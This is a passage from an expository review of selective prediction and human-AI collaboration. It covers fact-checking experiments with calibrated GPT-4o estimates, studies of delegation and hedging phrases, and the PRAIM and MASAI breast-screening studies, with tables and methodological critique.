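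These calculations assume that seeing 0.57 affects people the same way whether the AI gave every statement 0.57 or the number is the average for a mixed group. The assumption was slightly wrong in one arrangement. People who saw only the overall average were right on 68.9% of the statements rather than the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements the AI is sure about are also a little easier for people.

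### Accuracy under the five arrangements

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People between 0.33 and 0.69, the AI otherwise | The AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| People between 0.40 and 0.67, the AI otherwise | The average for these statements, 0.57 | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | The AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
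| People | One of three levels (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | The average for all statements, 0.65 | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

(In the first two rows, the accuracy on statements the AI decided comes from its calibrated estimates, and those statements count as taking no human time.)

If GPT-4o had decided every statement, it would have been right on 73.3% of them, which is 267 errors per 1,000. People who decided every statement and could see all its estimates made 277 errors per 1,000. When GPT-4o decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, there were 251 errors per 1,000, significantly fewer than under either of the other arrangements.

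For the statements that people decided, showing the estimate instead of the average raised overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. People took four seconds less per statement when the estimate was hidden, but they also received a narrower range of statements, which probably explains much of the saving. An organisation could reasonably choose between showing and hiding the estimate based on cost.

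Participants who saw only the average were given "0.57" as the AI's assessment of each statement and were not told that the model had abstained. The experiment therefore compares a specific prediction with a vague one. It does not measure the effect of announcing an abstention, which the wildlife and clinical experiments suggest can matter.

The results also show that telling people how common each answer is among the cases they receive can change their accuracy. Simulations that use recorded decisions may therefore be misleading if the people recorded didn't have that information. People who saw only the overall average were right on 61% of the statements with low estimates and 74% of those with high ones. A simulation would use these figures to predict how people would do if the AI sorted the statements into three groups. But people who knew each statement's group were right on 73% of the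 statements with low estimates and 78% of those with high ones.

### Why people underused the estimates

Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI whenever its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69. They departed from it too often, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false in the first stage, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

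Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of correcting one bias at a time. Correcting all of people's mistakes in combining the evidence would raise accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Giving them a realistic view of their own information would alone add 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. This analysis was not part of the registered plan and relies on further assumptions about how people form judgements. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other colleagues (2023) found the reverse among professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight, so training that helps amateurs recognise their limits might do little for a hospital.

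People also made less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an AI estimate of 1 than on one with an estimate of 0.5. In this experiment, hiding confident predictions to keep people attentive would have brought too little benefit to justify the loss of information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that showing the AI's assessments lowered the accuracy of people's own information by about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI scored below 0.25.

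Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment with recruiters that found a larger effect. In that experiment, Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort when the AI's assessments were more precise, and that they were more accurate with a less precise AI. If workers react that strongly, hiding the prediction or making it less precise may help.

Another possible response to underuse is to exaggerate the AI's confidence, for example by displaying 1 whenever the real estimate is 0.75 or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that one such scheme would reach 74.7% accuracy if people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned to discount the numbers, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for displaying the real estimates.

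### What changes with a stronger model

Agarwal and colleagues reused the 2024 curve to estimate how people would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements. They tested no new participants. With internet access, the newer model alone was right on 86.4% of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
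| People decide everything and see the estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases passed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement still passes about one statement in seven to people, but it improves on full automation by only about 0.4 percentage points. Most of those statements are close to the point where people and the AI do equally well. Letting people decide everything would do 3.4 points worse, even though they would see every estimate, because they would overrule the AI too often.

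These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model exactly as they did in 2024, but some might defer more to a model they knew was better. The true accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol is probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Why showing the prediction hurt in the wildlife experiment

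Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, while showing every estimate raised accuracy by about 3.5 points in the fact-checking experiment. But the wildlife participants saw only photographs that the model had deferred. The closest comparison in the fact-checking experiment is the 0.2-point gain from showing the estimate on uncertain statements, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

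The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference. Bondi and colleagues selected photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Agarwal and colleagues drew their statements at random, and when a calibrated AI's estimates are between 0.33 and 0.69, the answer it rates more likely is correct 50% to 69% of the time. With the natural mix of deferred photographs, the estimated harm in the wildlife experiment shrinks to about 0.7 points. The experiments then differ by roughly one point, which could be chance.

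If the gap is real, the task may contribute to it. Fact-checkers said they had consulted outside sources for 64% of the statements in the first stage, so they could often find out that the AI was wrong. Wildlife participants had only the photograph, which the model had also seen. According to Bondi and colleagues, the harm arose because people and the model found the same photographs difficult. There was little such overlap in fact-checking. When true and false statements were analysed separately, the correlation between the AI's estimates and the judgements people made without seeing them was only 0.13 to 0.20.

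The form of the message may matter too. A category such as "animal" looks the same whether the model is 51% or 99% sure, while a reader who sees an estimate of 0.57 can tell not to rely on it. Fact-checkers did as well with three levels of probability as with exact figures, so a rough indication of doubt may be enough. An experimenter could test whether the form matters by showing some people the category and others the probability for the same random sample of deferred photographs.

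*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) offers some support for showing people the model's confidence. In the study, 112 online workers guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, with different kinds of help from a model that was right on 75% of the chosen cases. Showing the model's uncertainty was enough to improve the workers' accuracy. Explanations of its predictions instead improved their understanding of the model. Accuracy also depended on how confident the workers were in their own answers.

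The experiment with clinicians supports withholding more strongly, because wrong predictions misled them badly. But its results depend on a rule that used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold.

### Who should choose when to use the model

In all these arrangements, the designer or the model determines which cases people get. People could instead choose which cases to give to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared the two approaches in experiments where people and an AI classified the same kinds of case. The AI alone was more accurate than people alone. The combination was more accurate than the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI.

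In the working-paper version, Fügener and colleagues (2019) attributed the difference to people's poor knowledge of their own abilities. They ruled out a dislike of algorithms because participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy they were given. The AI's performance improved even when it worked with people who performed badly. That makes sense if the AI passes on only the cases where its own accuracy is low, since even a weak recipient may then be above the break-even point.

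To delegate well, people need to know which cases they find hard. Suppose a person is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, half the cases are hard, and the AI is right on 75% of each kind. If she keeps the easy cases and gives the AI the hard ones, the team is right on 82.5% of all cases. If she can't tell which cases she finds hard and hands over half at random, the team is right on 72.5%, less than the AI would achieve alone. The fact-checkers' overconfidence would lead to the same kind of mistake.

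According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that delegation by an AI improved people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew that the AI was delegating. The size of the benefit could still differ between those who knew and those who didn't.

People may choose better when they set rules for whole groups of cases in advance. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, recruited 240 online workers to write rules for a model that detects abusive comments. Each rule was a keyword, and the system reported any comment that contained the keyword and that the model classed as abusive. The system ignored the model's predictions on comments that contained none of the keywords.

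The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task, which used either Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data or Reddit comments that were less like them. On both sites, reported comments were more likely to be abusive when the rules were combined with the model than when the model was used alone. The combination also beat keyword rules that reported every matching comment without using the model, but only on Wikipedia.

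The rules are a form of selective classification in which people choose where to trust the model instead of relying on a confidence score. This can help when the score is unreliable. On Reddit, only 58% of the comments the model reported were abusive, even at a threshold of 0.93. But nobody reviewed the comments outside the rules, so abuse that no participant had thought of stayed online. The method suits moderators who have far more comments than they could read, but not a hospital that has to decide every case.

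Experience with a model can also help people decide whether to use its answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed in nine teams alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of each game, an AI teammate could answer without consulting the people, and the team could lose points and its chance at the question if the answer was wrong. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, in effect withholding all its later answers in that part.

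Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than the researchers estimated they would have scored by leaving them active throughout. The teams obtained 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an AI later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, often after it had lost them points, and too early in another 18%. A control that muted the AI only on certain topics could have preserved more of its good answers.

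### When people ask a language model

The same quiz games included questions on which people always saw the AIs' answers. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answer 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Withholding both AI answers would have left the teams with their first answers and lost most of this gain.

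The gain is probably larger than ordinary users could expect, because the question writers deliberately chose material that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI. Teams may also have tried less hard on the first answer, since it earned no points. Gor and colleagues did not randomly vary which answers teams saw, so their study cannot measure the effect of selective withholding.

Teams kept 98.0% of their correct first answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time when they needed one. Unlike the wildlife participants, they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from being misled. The main danger was false confirmation, where one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

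A confidence threshold would have done little to prevent this. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence was hardly better than chance. The scores came from systems with different designs, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Teams learned to judge the answers in other ways, and their rate of picking the right answer when the AIs disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

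Someone asking a chatbot a question usually has no second AI or teammates to compare it with. The chatbot could abstain, or it could give an answer with a phrase of doubt, such as the "I'm not sure, but..." in the title of a 2024 study of reliance and trust by Kim, Liao and colleagues. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of responses in which people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

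| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase. The difference between 52% and 68% could therefore be chance, but the difference between 4% and 88% is far too large to be chance.

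With reliance this low, a doubtful phrase works almost like an abstention and can do the same harm, even though the answer is still on the screen. Suppose a chatbot would be right on 60% of some questions and the person asking would be right on 30% without it. If "I'm not sure" leads nearly everyone to ignore the answer, accuracy drops from 60% to little more than 30%. This matters in practice because "I'm not sure" was the chatbots' most common expression of doubt, with 2,338 occurrences. The fact-checkers' results suggest that a probability such as "about 60% likely" might let people use a doubtful answer without treating it as either certain or worthless.

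An outright "I don't know" also removes the answer, so the person has nothing to check or search for. The "No advice available" message in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but they did not measure how well people decided without the advice. An experimenter could compare the options by randomly assigning people to get a plain answer, the same answer with a probability, or "I don't know", and recording what they finally decide. Letting participants search elsewhere would make the result more realistic, since the value of "I don't know" depends on whether people look for a better answer or guess.

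## Systems in use: what breast screening shows about selective prediction

In the experiments described so far, no patient's health depended on the answers. In breast screening, radiologists have used selective models to screen hundreds of thousands of women, and researchers have recorded which women had cancer. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, although screening finds cancer in only about six women in 1,000. A model that could handle the clearly normal images and leave the rest to radiologists would save them much work.

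### A simulation with two thresholds

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested such a model on past mammograms from the German national programme. The model gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The system classes mammograms that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. It abstains on the rest, and a radiologist decides those cases without seeing the score.

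In the main version, the researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a validation set scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal mammograms scored below it. They then tested the system on 82,851 mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

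| Who decides | Mammograms correctly tagged normal by the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| The model alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, main version | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, set to clear more and warn less | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, set to clear less and warn more | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The model alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the main combination of the two did better than either alone. The model was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms where it was confident, so it could be used for those while radiologists read the ones it was bad at. Among 10,000 women, about 62 of them with cancer, a radiologist working with the model this way would catch one or two more cancers and wrongly flag about 100 fewer healthy women.

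Like the CoDoC results, these results come from decisions radiologists had made earlier, without the system. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. Their data included only cancers that the original screening had found, so a cancer that both readers had missed could not count for or against the system. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the system, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

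### The same design in routine screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of Vara's software in clinical use. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either thought it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

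Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could use either Vara's viewer or the ordinary one. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer. For 152,970 of these women, only one did.

| Software's score | What the radiologist saw in Vara's viewer | Share of the AI group | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A "normal" tag in the list of cases | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
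| In between | No mark | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
| High | No mark at first, then a warning if the radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

(The 39.1% is what remains after subtracting the other two groups.) The unmarked scans are the cases where the system withheld a prediction. Unlike the system in the simulation, this one left every decision to people, who could overrule a tag or a warning.

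The system displayed no message when it abstained, but a missing tag is still informative. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal (about 0.13 per 1,000) and 1,659 among the other 105,848 (about 15.7 per 1,000). A radiologist who gets to know the system therefore has good reason to look harder at an untagged scan. She may also feel reassured if she judges such a scan unsuspicious and no warning appears.

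### Why the radiologists' choices matter

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group had slightly fewer recalls, but the difference could be due to chance. Without adjustment, the AI group had more recalls, so the finding that the software did not increase them depends on the adjustment.

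Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their analysis because radiologists could see the normal tags before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to the ordinary one for the rest. The ordinary viewer could enlarge all four images of a patient at once, which Vara's initially could not. Consensus conferences also ran more smoothly when both readers had marked the images in the same program.

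This habit could badly distort a simple comparison. Suppose that software with no effect on how many cancers radiologists find tags 6,000 of 10,000 scans as normal, with 1 cancer among them, and that the other 4,000 include 60 cancers. If radiologists read all the tagged scans and half the others in the new viewer, they find 31 cancers among 8,000 women, or 3.9 per 1,000. In the old viewer they find 30 among 2,000, or 15 per 1,000. The software would appear to prevent radiologists from finding cancer. The real imbalance was much smaller, since the software classed scans as normal for 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the control group.

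The researchers therefore dropped their original analysis plan. They estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use Vara's viewer, depending on whether the scan was tagged, and gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be reported in the viewer as outside it. This corrects for differences between readers and for the tag, but not fully for anything a radiologist noticed in the image before choosing where to submit the report. When Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a dummy intervention in place of the software, the estimated effect was 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test does not rule out a moderate bias, which random assignment would have avoided.

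### Where the extra cancers came from

The warnings may explain most of the increase in detection. The software showed 2,233 of them in the AI group, and radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 women in the group, compared with an estimated total gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim seems too strong, because the second reader might have spotted some of them, and one suspicious reading was enough to send a case to a consensus conference.

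A warning is a confident prediction, the opposite of an abstention. The system held the warning back until the radiologist had judged the scan. This resembles the quiz in which teams committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, and it may have limited automation bias. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the warnings, whereas the simulation had assumed they would accept them automatically. Only follow-up can show how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer.

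The normal tags may have made radiologists less attentive, leading them to miss some cancers. The software also scored the scans that radiologists read without it, so the two groups can be compared. Among scans the software classed as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and about 23 per 100,000 in the control group. However, these figures are unadjusted and based on only 45 cancers, and a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged scan might have switched to the ordinary viewer. Even if the tags caused the whole difference, they would account for about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after warnings.

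Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags might make automation bias useful by discouraging needless recalls. The unadjusted figures don't show this effect. Among women whose scans the software classed as normal, radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 in the AI group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the control group.

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily improve health. About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never become dangerous. The adjusted rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused harm, the women who had them were treated unnecessarily.

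### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

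The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each level. Hernström and colleagues describe how one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only at the end of their reading. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

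| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false positives. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

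The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not establish a reduction. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher as no worse than double reading, and the result just meets that standard. This is still good news for a method that removed the second reader from most mammograms, since overlooked cancers should show up as interval cancers.

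The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers detected at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI support and 262 out of 355 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The second possibility looks less worrying than in PRAIM, because most of the additional cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of in situ cancer did not increase. Results from the next screening round could help to separate the two explanations.

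The software in MASAI scored every mammogram, however uncertain the prediction, so the trial did not test abstention. The mammograms most likely to show cancer got a second reader, whereas a selective classifier would send people the cases with the least certain predictions. A mammogram with a near-certain prediction of cancer would therefore get two readers in MASAI, although a second opinion might add more on a doubtful one.

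The trial supports giving some cases more human attention than others. But radiologists in the AI group could also see risk scores and marked areas, and the trial compared this combination with double reading. Its results cannot show that a single reading would be safe without those aids.

Sorting by risk also depends on how well the score ranks the cancers that human readers miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, in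 which case a second reader would not have helped.

### How well radiologists decide the unmarked scans

The break-even test requires the radiologists' accuracy on the scans the model leaves unmarked. Measuring whether the system changes that accuracy also requires the same radiologists' accuracy on similar scans without it. Neither figure can be worked out from detection and recall rates for a whole programme. In PRAIM's overall rates, a gain from the warnings could hide a loss on the unmarked scans. Such a loss is plausible because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments after the model abstained than they had without it.

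PRAIM's published totals allow only a rough comparison. Among scans that the software did not class as normal, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 per 1,000 in the control group. Leaving out the 204 cancers found after warnings lowers the AI group's rate to 13.7. This gives no sign that radiologists did worse on the unmarked scans, though that rate includes high-scoring scans where they suspected cancer before any warning appeared. The two groups also had different mixes of readers, and 36.4% of women in the AI group had dense breasts, compared with 31.4% in the control group. More importantly, radiologists' sensitivity on these scans also depends on the cancers they missed, which will emerge only as women develop symptoms or return for screening.

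A randomised trial could measure this directly. The software would score every mammogram, as it did in PRAIM, and a computer would randomly assign the unmarked ones to readers with or without Vara's viewer. Researchers would then follow the women for two years and count the interval cancers in each group. Because the trial would compare only unmarked scans, the benefit of the warnings would not affect the result.

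In MASAI, the researchers did not run the software on the control group's mammograms during the trial. Scoring the stored images afterwards would let them compare women with the same risk score whose mammograms were read by one reader with AI support or by two readers without it. Because the assignment was random, that comparison would show at which scores the second reader made a difference, but it would not provide evidence about abstention.

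### Saving work, and leaving scans unread

MASAI measured workload in readings, not hours. A radiologist may take longer over a mammogram when no colleague will check it, or when there are marked areas to review. PRAIM recorded reading time, but only in Vara's viewer, where the mean was 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the rest. Normal scans are probably quicker to read with or without a tag, so the difference does not show how much time the tag saved. PRAIM also found no reduction in consensus conferences, with about 11 per 100 women in both groups after adjustment.

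Neither measure captures fatigue or queues. A radiologist who no longer sees the easy scans may read fewer images but find each session more tiring. A trial could record how long scans wait and whether accuracy changes over a session.

The largest saving would come from not reading the normal-tagged scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if the software had cleared them automatically. That would have left 56.7% fewer scans to read. Compared with the control group, recalls would have been 15.0% lower and detection still 16.7% higher. Reading time would fall by less than the number of scans, because the tagged scans made up 59% of the AI group's total but only about 46% of its reading time.

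This calculation is again a simulation based on recorded decisions, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as they did when the normal ones were still in the list. But cancer would be more than twice as common among the remaining scans, and the galaxy experiment showed that people's judgements can change with the mix of cases. The change might help here, since people often overlook very rare targets. The simulation also counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans in the AI group, which were 20 in total, or about one in 7,700 tagged scans. Any cancers that both radiologists missed would add to the software's error rate.

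Showing that an error rate is this low takes a very large number of cases. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether software could recognise normal chest X-rays at a British hospital trust, using 522 past images, 458 of them normal. Five of the seven authors worked for the software's maker, Qure.ai. Even if a program cleared 400 images without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 130, at 95% confidence, so a test of that size can reveal a bad system but cannot show that leaving X-rays unread is safe.

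A threshold that was safe in testing may not be safe in a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites, where it did not affect the women's care. The researchers had earlier tested the software on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, but the new data differed enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. If a programme left scans tagged as normal unread, a similar shift that lowered the scores of cancers would put more of them below the threshold, where no radiologist would see them. Unless radiologists kept checking a sample of those scans, the problem would show up only in the interval cancers.
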